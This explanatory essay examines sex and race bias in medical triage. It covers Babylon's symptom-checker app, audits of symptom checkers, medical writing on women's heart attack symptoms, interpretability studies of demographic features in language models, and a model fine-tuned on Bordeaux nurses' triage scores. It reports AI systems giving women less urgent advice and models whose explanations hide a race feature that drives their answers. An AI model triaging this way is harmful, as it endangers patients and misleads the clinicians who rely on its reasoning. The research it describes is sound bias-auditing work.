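The app also gave bad advice for a male patient. In February 2020 the doctor identified himself as David Watkins, an oncologist at London's Royal Marsden hospital, and demonstrated the app on the BBC program Newsnight. Telecare Aware describes the patient as an older male smoker with chest pain, and MedCity News gives his age as 67. The app suggested gastritis or a sickle cell crisis, a complication of an inherited blood disease, and told him to see his family doctor within six hours. A cardiologist on the program said a heart attack was far more likely. So the app's handling of chest pain was faulty for reasons beyond the patient's sex, and the 2019 pair may overstate how reliably it gave men safe advice.

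Babylon responded by calling Watkins a troll. Telecare Aware reports that, by Babylon's count, he had run 2,400 tests and only about 100 raised any concern. Watkins had chosen the cases himself, and he told Pulse (*Babylon launches ‘troll’ attack on doctor who tested AI app*) that they were red-flag presentations and common complaints such as colds. A failure rate of 4% means little without knowing how many of the cases were emergencies. Babylon also said the app had been used millions of times without one report of harm, but the company would rarely hear of a heart attack in someone who had stayed at home on the app's advice.

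### The regulator

Before the 2019 test, Britain's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), had heard concerns that the app missed heart attack symptoms. Medical Brief's *High-profile health app under scrutiny after 'serious failures' complaints* cites a Financial Times report that the agency questioned Babylon after a doctor complained that the app had missed symptoms of a heart attack and a blood clot in the leg. In February 2019, according to Sharkey, the agency issued a notice saying Babylon had changed several elements in response to complaints. Watkins told Pulse that he alerted the agency again that month, received a reply in August, and went public because he thought patients were still at risk.

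He met the agency's officials in October 2020. Afterwards its clinical director for devices, Duncan McPherson, wrote to him, "Your concerns are all valid and ones that we share." *Regulator has concerns over symptom checker app* (Lintern, 2021) also reports that McPherson considered several of the issues outside the agency's remit, and that planned rules that would have given it more power over such software were no longer due to take effect. By then Babylon had accepted 20 of Watkins's examples as errors. The company replied that the agency had made no public statement about the product's safety and had imposed no penalty.

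The MHRA refused a request for its correspondence with doctors about Babylon because the law bars it from releasing information about investigations that would identify a manufacturer (*Freedom of Information request about Babylon Health correspondence*, 2021). The public therefore cannot learn whether the agency ever examined the difference between the man's result and the woman's, or asked to see the probabilities behind it.

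### What the audits measured

Independent researchers had been testing symptom checkers since *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage* (Semigran, Linder and colleagues, 2015), which ran 45 vignettes through 23 free ones. A third of the cases needed emergency care, a third ordinary medical care and a third only self-care. According to *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, the cases came from textbooks and similar material, two physicians decided the correct answer for each, and most later studies copied the procedure. The checkers listed the correct diagnosis first in 34% of tests and gave appropriate triage advice in 57%, with individual checkers ranging from 33% to 78% on triage. Most triage errors were overly cautious.

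Five years later, Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues (2022), in *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, tested 22 apps on the same 45 cases. Overall triage accuracy was similar (a median of 55.8%, against 59.1% before), but the mix of errors had changed. Some checkers never recommend self-care, which makes them look better on emergencies, so the last two columns below exclude them.

| Care the case needed | Correct advice in 2015, all checkers | Correct advice in 2015, 11 checkers | Correct advice in 2020, 17 checkers |
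|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 80% | 79% | 57% |
| Ordinary medical care | 55% | 58% | 72% |
| Self-care | 33% | 46% | 46% |

In 2015 these checkers made almost three overtriage errors for every undertriage error, but by 2020 the two were nearly equal. The median app in the 2020 sample recognized 52% of emergencies, compared with 73% for the median layperson given the same cases. Developers may have responded to complaints about needless visits, as Babylon had set out to do from the start, but the study did not test this. The two samples also differ because only eight of the 15 triage checkers from 2015 were still available. One non-native English speaker without clinical training entered all the cases in 2020.

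The apps in the 2020 sample gave wrong triage advice in 38% of the tests where they put the right diagnosis first, and about half of those errors were undertriage. The table that links diseases to urgency is therefore a source of error separate from the disease probabilities.

*Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025), the newest review comparing symptom checkers with language models, draws on 19 studies. Triage accuracy ranged from 11.5% to 90.0% for symptom checkers, from 57.8% to 76.0% for language models and from 47.3% to 62.4% for laypeople. Symptom checkers varied the most, with the best scoring above every language model and the worst far below, although the studies used different cases. In *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* (2025), one current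 checker correctly triaged 91% of a harder set of real cases that someone had already triaged wrongly.

Neither Semigran and colleagues nor Schmieding and colleagues varied the patient's sex or race, since each vignette had one fixed patient. The ranges in Kopka and colleagues' review are also for accuracy and don't compare two versions of a case. Ito, Kadomatsu and colleagues (2023) looked for racial differences in triage in *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4*, but they tested a language model.

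An audit of this design would probably have missed the fault in Babylon's app. Suppose one of the 15 emergencies is a heart attack in a man, and a checker sends him to hospital but would tell a woman with the same symptoms to stay at home. The audit would mark the case correct. If the patient were a woman instead, the checker's score would fall by one case in 45, or 2.2 percentage points. The best checker in the 2015 audit scored 78%, with a confidence interval from 64% to 91%, so a change of that size would be too small to detect. The error would also look like an ordinary mistake about chest pain, because nobody had entered the same symptoms for a man.

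Babylon's own trial had this weakness. Razzaki and colleagues gave 100 vignettes to the program and to doctors, and an independent judge found the program's triage safe in 97.0% of cases, against an average of 93.1% for the doctors. Every vignette again had a single patient. When they weighted each case by how common its disease is, the share of cases in which the program listed the right disease rose from 80.0% to 97.9%, while the doctors' average barely changed. A program that relies on base rates should do well on this measure, because the measure gives the least weight to the diseases the program is most likely to overlook.

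The researchers could easily have entered every vignette a second time with the sex changed, but 45 cases are too few to measure how often a checker's advice would change. A checker that changed its advice in 5% of pairs would do so in about two of the 45. The researchers would have needed many more cases, or a set concentrated on complaints such as chest pain, where base rates differ between men and women.

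Reading the table is a quicker way to test a checker like Babylon's. The company's chief scientist told Undark that staff could "look under the hood" and follow the program's reasoning. A base rate that differs by sex, combined with a penalty for overtriage, can lead a checker to give a woman less urgent advice than a man with the same symptoms, even without a language model, biased prose or records of nurses' decisions. A developer can correct this fairly easily by changing the penalty or adding a rule that sends anyone of 60 with sudden chest pain to hospital. A language model has no table entry for heart attacks in women of 60, and it first learned whatever it has instead from text.

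## What medical text says about who has heart attacks

Doctors have long sorted chest pain into typical and atypical. According to *Typical and Atypical Symptoms of Acute Coronary Syndrome*, typical pain is dull, heavy, tight or crushing and occurs in the chest, arm or jaw. Atypical pain occurs in the back or upper abdomen, or feels like burning, stabbing or indigestion. The description of typical pain is based largely on men. Rance and Kesselman (2026), in *Gender-Based Disparities in the Evaluation and Management of Acute Coronary Syndromes*, note that heart trials have included too few women, especially young women, and that this has hindered the development of diagnostic criteria for women without chest pain.

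The main US guideline on chest pain, the *Guideline for the Evaluation and Diagnosis of Chest Pain* (Gulati, Levy and colleagues, 2021), advises clinicians to stop using the word "atypical". It explains that the word was meant for heart pain without the classic features, but that clinicians more often use it to mean that the heart is not the cause, so a colleague may take it as reassurance. The guideline recommends "cardiac", "possibly cardiac" and "noncardiac" instead, which the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* shortens to "Noncardiac Is In. Atypical Is Out." The new terms state what the clinician suspects, which a triage nurse needs to know, rather than how the patient compares with a standard patient. The recommendation is in the strongest class, although the committee rated the evidence for it as limited.

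The guideline itself still contains traces of the old idea. One table lists stabbing or sharp pain among the symptoms that may occur in women, older patients and people with diabetes. Elsewhere, it treats sharp pain as a sign that the heart is less likely to be the cause. A reader who combines the two statements will suspect the heart less often in women.

### What patients report

Medical writers still disagree about which heart attack symptoms are most common in women. Rance and Kesselman write that women with acute coronary syndrome "most commonly present with non-classic and non-specific symptoms", such as breathlessness, vomiting and jaw discomfort. American Heart Association News calls chest pain the most common heart attack symptom in both sexes. Some texts support both views. Rance and Kesselman later report that over 80% of young women had chest pain. *Atypical Presentations of Myocardial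 Infarction*, a review of case reports, says that nearly 92% of patients in general have chest pain, then shortly afterward warns that women "often present with atypical symptoms".

The patient data mostly support the Heart Association. Gulati and colleagues cite a study of patients aged 55 or younger with infarctions, in which 87% of women and 89.5% of men had chest pain. In a trial of 1,941 patients with suspected acute coronary syndrome, 92% of women and 91% of men had chest pain, and women with a confirmed infarction had "typical" symptoms more often than men did (77% against 59%). Women also tend to have other symptoms. *Symptoms of Infarction in Women*, which pools 15 studies with 10,730 patients, found that women were 1.67 times as likely as men to have palpitations and 1.4 times as likely to have nausea or vomiting, but only 1.13 times as likely to be short of breath.

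Older patients fit the classic picture less well. *Management of Acute Coronary Syndromes in Older People* reports that 44% of older adults with an infarction do not name chest pain as their main symptom. It also reports that, among patients whose infarctions do not raise the ST segment of the ECG, women are less likely than men to name chest pain as their main symptom. The Victorian patients over 50 showed the same difference between the sexes.

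Much of the disagreement arises because some studies count chest pain whenever a patient has it, and others only when it is the main complaint. Vargas, Messman and Levy (2021), in *Nuances in the Evaluation of Chest Pain in Women*, write that women are more likely than men to name an accompanying symptom as the primary one. A woman who tells the nurse that she is exhausted, and mentions pressure in her chest only when asked, will count as having chest pain in one study and as lacking it in another. Studies also differ on which symptoms are typical. Jaw pain is typical in the definition above, but Rance and Kesselman call it non-classic, and *Atypical Presentations at Risk for Diagnostic Errors in Internal Medicine* reports that studies define "atypical" differently even for acute coronary syndrome. There is good evidence that women often have extra symptoms, but it is wrong to say that they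 usually lack chest pain. The woman of 48 with chest pressure and nausea is typical by almost any definition.

A model is pretrained on both accounts, but very little of the text comes from guidelines. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical corpus of 89 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). About one token in 3,000 comes from clinical guidelines, and nearly all the rest come from scientific papers. The 2021 change therefore reaches a model mainly through papers whose authors adopted it, alongside decades of papers whose authors had no reason to.

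### How a frequent pairing becomes a probability

A small invented corpus shows how a language model's predictions come from repeated wording. Each of its 300 sentences begins "the woman with chest pain had" or "the man with chest pain had" and ends in one of three ways.

| Ending | Sentences about women | Sentences about men | Probability after "woman" | Probability after "man" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
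| a heart attack | 30 | 120 | 30% | 60% |
| anxiety | 50 | 30 | 50% | 15% |
| reflux | 20 | 50 | 20% | 25% |

During pretraining, the model pays a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the ending that actually came next. If a share $q_i$ of the sentences have ending *i* and the model gives that ending the probability $p_i$, the average penalty is

$$-\sum_i q_i \ln p_i$$

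which is lowest when every $p_i$ equals $q_i$. A model that ignored sex would do best with the pooled shares (50%, 27% and 23%), at an average penalty of 1.04. If it uses the patient's sex, it can reach the shares in the table and a penalty of 0.97, so training pushes it to do so. Whether the sentences are true makes no difference. Both columns also exaggerate heart attacks, since Gulati and colleagues report that only 5.1% of chest pain patients in US emergency departments have acute coronary syndrome.

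A model can then exaggerate what it has learned. If it always gives its most probable answer, it will answer "anxiety" for every woman, although 30% of the women in its text had a heart attack. Something like this happens in practice. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025), Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues prompted OLMo-7B-Instruct, an openly available model, to write cases of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. It made the patient a woman 98% of the time, while about 64% of US patients are women. The sampling setting they used for such cases explains little of this difference, because it raises each probability to the power 1/0.7 and rescales, which would turn 64% into about 69%.

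In real text, unlike the invented corpus, the words around a pairing can also reverse its meaning. Vargas and colleagues describe a 45-year-old woman, going through a divorce, whose chest pain came on when she felt anxious. Her ECG showed no sign of a heart attack, and her first troponin result was below the usual cutoff. Doctors admitted her after a second test and found a tear in the wall of a coronary artery. A program that counts nearby words would record one more pairing of a woman, chest pain and anxiety. A model predicting the next word also trains on the sentences about the artery, and might learn from them that anxiety in such a patient does not rule out a heart problem.

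### Counting diseases in The Pile

*Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) counted how often words for 89 diseases appeared near words for six racial and ethnic groups and three genders in The Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of English text made for training language models. Each appearance of a disease word and a group word within the same window of at most 250 tokens counted as one pairing.

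They then tested Pythia and Mamba, two model families pretrained only on The Pile. For each disease and group, they fed the models ten sentences such as "[Disease] patients are usually [group] in America" and averaged the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. They used these averages to rank the groups for each disease and compared the result with the ranking by pairings in The Pile. For 15 diseases, they could also compare it with the ranking by prevalence in a US health survey.

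Their measure of agreement was Kendall's tau. For *n* groups, let *C* be the number of pairs of groups that two rankings put in the same order and *D* the number they put in opposite orders:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Identical rankings score 1 and reversed rankings score −1. A ranking by sex has only one pair to compare, so each disease scores 1 or −1, and an average near zero means the model orders men and women correctly for about half the diseases.

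Tau against the survey was near zero for Pythia and Mamba models of every size, for both race and gender. Tau against the pairings in The Pile was usually higher, especially for gender. This is fairly weak evidence that the models absorbed associations from their text, because the group with the highest score often differed from the group with the most pairings, and larger models generally followed the text less closely than smaller ones. No model trained on other text, including the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, had a tau above 0.35 against the survey. Further training on human preferences or biomedical text did not correct this mismatch.

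The figures for heart attack show how hard such counts are to interpret.

| Group | Pairings with heart attack in The Pile | Cases per 10,000 people in the US survey | Rank given by Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 278,053 | 400 | 2 of 2 |
| Women | 215,545 | 210 | 1 of 2 |
| White | 53,936 | 350 | 3 of 5 |
| Black | 35,829 | 260 | 2 of 5 |
| Hispanic | 5,863 | 110 | 5 of 5 |
| Asian | 6,034 | 90 | 1 of 5 |
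| Indigenous | 2,436 | 300 | 4 of 5 |

Men account for 56% of the Pile's pairings of heart attack with men or women, but the survey rates imply that they should account for about 66%. The Pile also pairs mental illness with men more often than with women (514,463 against 452,074), although it is more common among women in the survey. For every 100 pairings with mental illness, men have 54 with heart attack and women have 48. In the survey, the figures are 22 and 8. A model that copied the Pile's counts would distinguish between the sexes much less than one that reproduced the true rates.

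The text could still be a cause of undertriage. A window of 250 tokens also picks up the "he" that refers to the doctor or the patient's son, which makes any real difference harder to detect. Mental illness is much broader than anxiety, and nobody counted "chest pain" or the patient's age, so the figures cannot show what The Pile contains about younger women. But they are evidence against the simple idea that models undertriage women because heart attack appears mostly beside words for men.

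The comparison by race mixes counts of pairings, which depend on a group's size, with rates, which do not. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (Hansen, Andersen and colleagues, 2024) lists each group's share of the US population. Multiplying those shares by the survey's rates ranks the groups by number of heart attacks as white, Black, Hispanic, Asian, Indigenous. The Pile has the same order, except that Hispanic and Asian, nearly tied in the text, change places. Its ranking has a tau of 0.2 against the rates and 0.8 against the number of cases. The count for Black patients is still far too high relative to white patients, perhaps partly because "black" is also a color. Chen and colleagues could not separate race from phrases such as "white blood cells" at this scale.

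The test sentences have a weakness that matters more for triage. They measure which group is most associated with a disease, but a nurse needs to know which disease a given patient has. In the invented corpus, women make up 20% of the heart attack sentences, but a woman's probability of a heart attack is 30%. If writers produced twice as many sentences about women with the same mix of endings, women's share of the heart attack sentences would rise to 33%, but a woman's probability of a heart attack would stay at 30%. Llama 3's rankings also look like a product of the test sentences, since it ranked women and Asian people first for all 15 diseases, while women lead in only six, judging by the survey.

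*Seeds of Stereotypes*, a forerunner of Cross-Care, counted demographic terms near mentions of 18 diseases in a larger corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens, and compared the counts with the patients GPT-4 produced when asked to write a case. Only 8% of disease mentions had a racial term within the 100-word window, while 43% had a gender term. The corpus somewhat overrepresented Black patients with hypertension, and GPT-4 overrepresented them far more. GPT-4 also overrepresented Hispanic patients with tuberculosis, whom the corpus underrepresented. Hansen and colleagues suggest that a model may link race to a disease through a third idea, such as poverty, which would be missed by counting how often race and disease terms appear together.

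Outsiders cannot repeat this work for the main commercial chatbots. Their developers rarely disclose the training text, and Chen and colleagues left out models available only through a company's interface because most providers do not release the scores.

### Where a model represents sex and race

Researchers can also look inside an open model to see whether a patient's sex affects its clinical judgments. Ahsan and colleagues did this with activation patching, which takes activations (the lists of numbers that each layer produces for later layers to use) from one text and inserts them while the model processes another. They asked OLMo for a case of a disease that it nearly always gives to women. They then ran the sentence "The patient is Male" through the model, saved the activations at the word "Male", and inserted them at the name of the disease while the model was writing the case.

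Inserting activations at the 18th layer, a middle one, and at least doubling their strength made the model describe every patient with sarcoidosis or multiple sclerosis as a man. In one example, the rest of the case barely changed. Activations taken from the word "prostate" worked equally well, even outside medicine, where they changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about people in jobs such as nursing. Race was harder to locate. It involved an early layer and several middle ones, and changing it required inserting activations at several layers at once and worked less completely.

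Ahsan and colleagues next tested a clinical judgment. They took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, replaced words such as "she" and "female" with "patient", inserted either the male or the female activations, and asked whether the patient was at risk of depression. Averaged over four versions of the question, OLMo answered yes 3.5 percentage points more often for the "female" patient than for the "male" one, although the summaries were identical. For race, it answered yes 8.3 points more often for the "Black" patient than for the "white" one, but this gap varied widely with the wording. Depression is diagnosed more often in women, so the model may have been applying a base rate to patients whose records already contained better evidence.

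This shows a path from a patient's sex to a clinical answer in one fairly small model. Nobody has traced the same path for chest pain and urgency. Ahsan and colleagues looked at diagnosis using a single case for each comparison. The correct answer's place in the model's list differed by an average of 0.24 between male and female patients and 0.08 between Black and white patients, too little to change most decisions.

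### Race in notes that do not mention it

A clinical note can carry information about a patient's race without naming it, through diagnoses, social history or the way staff write. Ahsan and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Hammaad Adam and others as evidence that models can infer a patient's race from notes that don't state it.

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, looked for signals of patients' race inside two small versions of Google's Gemma 2. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's activations down into thousands of features that people can often interpret. Only 4.3% of their hospital discharge summaries mentioned race, but a single feature separated Black from white patients with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen Black patient's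 note scores higher on the feature than a randomly chosen white patient's, so guessing would give 0.5.

The explicit mentions may have contributed more to those scores than one would expect from the 4.3% figure. If Black patients were a small minority of the sample and staff recorded race mainly for them, a large share of their notes could contain such mentions. But the feature also responded to other text, including references to cocaine use, gunshot wounds, incarceration and pregnancy-related high blood pressure, which is more common in Black women.

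Ahsan and Wallace gave the models 500 hospital summaries and asked whether each patient was likely to become belligerent. Strengthening the feature raised the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger, while strengthening a feature for white patients changed it by −1 and 9 points. The researchers chose the strength partly by how many "yes" answers it produced, so these figures don't estimate how much race matters in ordinary use. The contrast between the two features is more informative. None of the models' explanations for their answers mentioned race, so reading them would not have revealed the cause.

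In a simple task, the smaller model was asked to write cases of cocaine abuse, and it made 88% of the patients Black. Turning the feature off lowered this to 46%, while an instruction to avoid stereotypes lowered it only to 64%. On tasks with real patient notes, turning the feature off did not reliably reduce bias.

### The missing experiment

None of this work shows that a particular kind of medical text causes undertriage. The direct test would be to train one copy of a model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the passages that call women's symptoms atypical or explain their chest pain as anxiety, then compare the two on counterfactual pairs. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment with triage as the outcome.

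Maslenkova and colleagues came closest. They trained nine models from scratch, one for each combination of three designs (GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral) and three corpora of 89 billion tokens each (their medical corpus and two drawn from general text). They gave the models cases of patients in pain, with and without a stated ethnicity, gender or age, and measured how the added word changed the probability of each painkiller. Their score for a group is the number of drugs that became significantly more probable minus the number that became less probable.

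Both the training text and the model's design affected the results. For Black patients, models trained on the medical corpus tended to make painkillers more probable, while models trained on general text tended to make them less probable. For elderly patients, models trained on the medical corpus underprescribed opioids, while models trained on general text mostly overprescribed them. Of the three models trained on the medical corpus, only the GPT-2 version underprescribed opioids to women, so knowing a model's training text would not have been enough to predict which patients it would disadvantage.

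The experiment also compared whole corpora, so it cannot link a bias to any particular type of passage. The models had between 124 million and 179 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while widely used models have billions. Maslenkova and colleagues suspect that larger models may be less sensitive to demographic words, but they lacked the computing power to check. Limited computing power is also an obstacle to a triage experiment, because a model small enough for a university to train twice may be too weak to triage patients sensibly with either version of the text.

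## A model trained on nurses' triage decisions in Bordeaux

Fine-tuning an existing model on one hospital's triage scores takes far less computing than pretraining one, and it gives the most direct test of whether a model inherits undertriage. Guerra-Adames and colleagues did this with records from Bordeaux University Hospital, mainly to study the nurses. If a model copies the nurses' scores closely, changing one detail in a record and scoring it again may show how much that detail influenced the nurses. The team's first paper on the method, *Uncovering Judgment Biases in Emergency Triage* (Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez et al., 2025), borrowed the idea from tests for discrimination in hiring.

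### Learning to score like a nurse

The hospital's adult emergency department recorded 520,621 admissions between 2013 and 2021. The team excluded visits from before 2016, because France had since introduced a new five-level scale, as well as incomplete records, patients under 18, and conditions that occur in only one sex. They also excluded level 1, because staff often take patients in immediate danger straight to a resuscitation room without recording a level. That left 144,888 visits, half for training and half for testing.

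The researchers turned each visit into a string of text containing the patient's age, sex, complaint, vital signs and history, the nurse's notes, and how full the department was. The string also included the nurse's sex, years of experience and triage training. They then fine-tuned Mistral NeMo 12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, to complete each string with the score the nurse had recorded, from 2 to 5.

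They measured its agreement with the nurses by weighted kappa. Let $O_{ij}$ be the share of patients who got score *i* from the nurse and *j* from the model, and $E_{ij}$ the share expected if the model had handed out the same scores at random. Then

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

An error of one level counts 1 and an error of two levels counts 4. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and random scoring gives 0.

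The model's kappa was 0.718. Bordeaux nurses put 17.5% of patients at level 2, 41.2% at level 3, 35.1% at level 4 and 6.2% at level 5. A model that assigned levels at random in those proportions would have an average squared error of about 1.37, so a kappa of 0.718 corresponds to an average of about 0.39. A model would have roughly that average error if it missed the nurse's score by one level for a third of patients and almost never by more. The Bordeaux model was within one level of the nurse's score for 98.9% of patients.

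Published comparisons of two people triaging the same patients give kappas of 0.61 to 0.81, so the model agreed with the nurses about as well as nurses agree with each other. But it had an advantage over a second nurse because it read notes by the person who chose the score, which may already reflect how worried that nurse was. Models at least twice its size did no better, while a simpler method based on word counts reached only 0.50.

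### Changing the patient's sex

A second model, Mistral Small 24B, then produced a counterfactual version of each test record. Its prompt contained seven worked examples and an instruction to change every reference to the patient's sex and nothing else. The model rewrote the sex field, the history of the present illness and the past medical history. In French this changes many words, because adjectives and participles take the patient's gender.

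Two members of the team, a doctoral researcher and an emergency physician, checked 500 of the Bordeaux rewrites. They agreed on 494 and disagreed on whether the model had changed every reference in the other six. Neither classed any rewrite as a failure, meaning one that changed or invented clinical information.

The fine-tuned model then scored both versions. It always gave its most probable score, so identical text would get the same score. Any difference between the two scores came from the rewriting, though the cause could be the new wording rather than the change in the patient's sex.

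The team repeated the experiment with a model fine-tuned on 38,216 admissions from the Boston hospital whose records Young and Matthews used, and tested it on another 38,216. These records are a less natural test of triage because their free text comes from discharge notes, which doctors write at the end of a hospital stay. The researchers used a keyword search to remove sections that a triage nurse could not have seen.

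The shares for women and men below combine men's records rewritten as women's with women's records rewritten as men's.

| | Bordeaux | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs tested | 72,444 | 38,216 |
| Weighted kappa with the nurses | 0.718 | 0.603 |
| Flip rate | 8.4% | 28.2% |
| Woman's version less urgent | 4.8% | 15.2% |
| Man's version less urgent | 3.7% | 13.0% |
| Gap between the two | 1.1 points (0.9 to 1.3) | 2.2 points (1.7 to 2.7) |
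| Female-to-male undertriage ratio | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The gap is twice as large in Boston because scores changed more than three times as often there, although the changes were slightly less one-sided. The Boston rewrites altered the notes less than the French ones did, so heavier editing can't explain the more frequent changes. The Boston model agreed less well with the nurses, and more of its scores were probably close to the boundary between two levels, where a trivial edit can move them. These changes raise the flip rate but largely cancel out in the gap.

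Other papers still cite a larger figure for Bordeaux. Young and Matthews, for example, give about 2.1%. Changing men's records to women's moved scores toward less urgent by a net 1.3 points, and changing women's records to men's moved them toward more urgent by a net 0.8. The older figure is probably the sum of these two. But both measure the same difference between a woman's and a man's version, in different sets of patients, so they should be averaged, weighted by the number of records, which gives the current figure of 1.1.

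The estimated gap was also larger in the first paper. *Cognitive biases in healthcare* (2025), a press release about that paper from Inserm, France's national medical research institute, says that around 5% of women's cases came out as less critical and 1.81% as more critical, a net difference of 3.2 points. The similar comparison now gives 1.3 points. The first paper used other models, so the size of the gap may depend on which model is trained on the nurses' decisions. The researchers also say that they haven't repeated the fine-tuning from different random starting points, which would show how much the result varies by chance.

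### Middle levels

The gap was largest among records that the model had first put at level 3. In Boston, 29.2% of women's records at this level were rated more urgent when rewritten as men's, compared with 25.2% of men's records rewritten as women's. The odds ratio for men's records relative to women's was 0.81 (0.75 to 0.88). The difference was larger in Bordeaux, where the odds ratio was 0.62 (0.55 to 0.69).

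At level 1, which only the Boston data included, the model rated about 26% of records as less urgent whether the patient's sex was changed from male to female or from female to male. The model was unstable there too, but its errors did not favor either sex. This fits the idea that a patient's sex matters most when the clinical picture is unclear.

The gap's effect on patients would also depend on where it falls on the triage scale. Guerra-Adames and colleagues point out that a move from level 3 to level 4 on the US scale may reflect how many tests a nurse expects rather than how urgent the case is. But hardly any patients in the Boston sample were at level 4, so most changes there must have crossed the boundary between levels 2 and 3, which does concern urgency. The French scale is based more on waiting time, with each less urgent level allowing a longer wait to see a doctor.

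### Text and table pull in different directions

The team also tested whether the model was responding to the sex field in the table or to words such as "she" in the notes. In one test they removed the sex field and switched the patient's sex in the notes. In the other they removed the notes and switched the field. The results look strange, because changing the notes made scores more urgent on balance whether men became women or women became men, while changing the field made them less urgent in both directions.

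Guerra-Adames and colleagues conclude that the sex field and the cues in the text influence the model in opposite directions. That doesn't seem right, because an effect of sex should reverse when the change of sex reverses. The shift is the same both ways, so it must come from something else. The likely cause is that the model learned from complete records and then scored incomplete ones, or that the rewriting itself made a note sound more serious.

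To separate the effect of editing from the effect of sex, let *c* be the shift that any edit of this kind causes, and *s* the effect of describing the patient as a woman rather than a man. Rewriting men's records as women's then causes a shift of *c* + *s*, and rewriting women's records as men's causes a shift of *c* − *s*, so *s* is half the difference between the two shifts. This assumes that sex matters equally in both sets of records. The shifts below are in percentage points, and positive numbers mean less urgent.

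| What changed in the Bordeaux records | Men's records made female | Women's records made male | Shift from editing (*c*) | Effect of sex (*s*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and sex field | +1.3 | −0.8 | +0.3 | +1.1 |
| Notes only | −10.3 | −12.3 | −11.3 | +1.0 |
| Sex field only | +3.8 | +3.8 | +3.8 | 0.0 |

On this reading, the notes alone produce nearly the whole gap and the sex field alone produces none. The field-only result deserves little weight, though, because 31.9% of scores changed without the notes, and a model in that state is not performing the task it was trained on. The calculation also explains why the average score in the paper's field-only test is slightly less urgent for women (by 0.006 of a level). The Bordeaux test set has more men's records than women's, so a shift that is equal in both directions doesn't quite cancel in an average over all pairs.

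### Did the gap come from the nurses?

To check whether the gap came from pretraining instead, the researchers trained a smaller model from scratch on only the hospital's own training records. If the two halves of its result are combined as above, describing a patient as a woman made its score less urgent by about 0.7 points, compared with 1.1 for the pretrained model. Most of the gap therefore appears without any general pretraining. The remaining 0.4 points might come from pretraining, but the smaller model also had a different design and agreed less well with the nurses (0.634), and the intervals for the two models partly overlap.

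The gap also varied with the sex of the triage nurse. When the nurse was a woman, rewriting men's records as women's shifted them by a net 1.6 points toward less urgent, and rewriting women's records as men's shifted them by a net 1.0 point toward more urgent. When the nurse was a man, both shifts were close to zero. The records included the nurse's sex, so the model could learn different patterns for male and female nurses. Guerra-Adames and colleagues argue that an arbitrary quirk of the model would not vary in this way, and that the gap therefore reflects something in the records.

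That is reasonable evidence, though it does little to explain why female nurses' scores would differ. The researchers mention that bias may be stronger when the nurse and patient are of the same sex. Their figures don't support this, because the shift for female nurses was larger in male patients' records. Male nurses had triaged only about a fifth of the patients, so the estimates for male nurses are much less precise. The first paper also reports that the gap was larger when patients reported more pain and smaller when the nurse had more experience.

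Interviews with ten triage nurses in Bordeaux and Paris, reported by Avalos-Fernandez, Cohen and colleagues in *Detecting Human Bias in Emergency Triage Using LLMs*, give no simple psychological explanation for the bias. The sex stereotype most of the nurses knew was that men are the ones who complain, and not all of them believed it. The model's scores suggested less bias with experience, although the nurses' accounts might lead one to expect more. They said that beginners follow the guidelines more closely, while experienced nurses rely partly on gut feeling.

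The nurses' own scores provide a more direct check for differences by sex. In 273,151 visits to the Bordeaux department, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues found that men had 0.81 times women's odds of getting a 3 rather than a 2, after adjustment for age and the nurse's sex. The difference reversed at the less urgent end, where men had 1.15 times women's odds of getting a 4 rather than a 3. The model's gap at level 3 matches the first finding. But the analysis did not adjust for the patient's complaint, so part of either difference may reflect differences in men's and women's illnesses.

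Boston's records allow a fuller adjustment. *Demographic Factors Associated with Triage Acuity, Admission and Length of Stay* (Coggan, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) matched men and women on complaint, pain, vital signs, and how and when they arrived, across 389,835 visits. Men had 1.16 times women's odds of being rated 1 or 2 (1.14 to 1.18). If nurses gave 35% of women one of those ratings, they would give one to about 38% of men. The model's gap is in the same direction and roughly similar in size, although its Boston sample was a smaller and older group of patients.

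So the Bordeaux model very probably inherited at least part of its gap from nurses' decisions. But a model can exaggerate a small difference in its training data, as OLMo did with sarcoidosis, or lose it, and the researchers say they can't yet tell whether their model did either.

In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), fine-tuning also made the open model Qwen2.5-7B less sensitive to added non-clinical information. To check that the fine-tuned model wasn't just ignoring additions, the researchers added severe pain that nothing relieved, and 89.8% of its scores became more urgent. Adding an active seizure had the same effect on nearly every case.

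### Training without the patient's sex

If the model learned to use patients' sex, removing that information from its training data should remove the gap. The team tested this only on the Boston records. They used a language model to replace gendered words in the notes with neutral ones, deleted the sex field, and fine-tuned Mistral NeMo again on the result.

They could not compare pairs, because the male and female versions of a record are identical once the patient's sex is removed. Instead, they compared the average scores of the real men and women in the test set. The original model had rated men as more urgent by 0.033 of a level (0.021 to 0.045). The retrained model's difference was 0.0005 (−0.013 to 0.013). Its kappa with the nurses was 0.627, up from 0.603 for the original model, so removing the patient's sex did not reduce its agreement with them.

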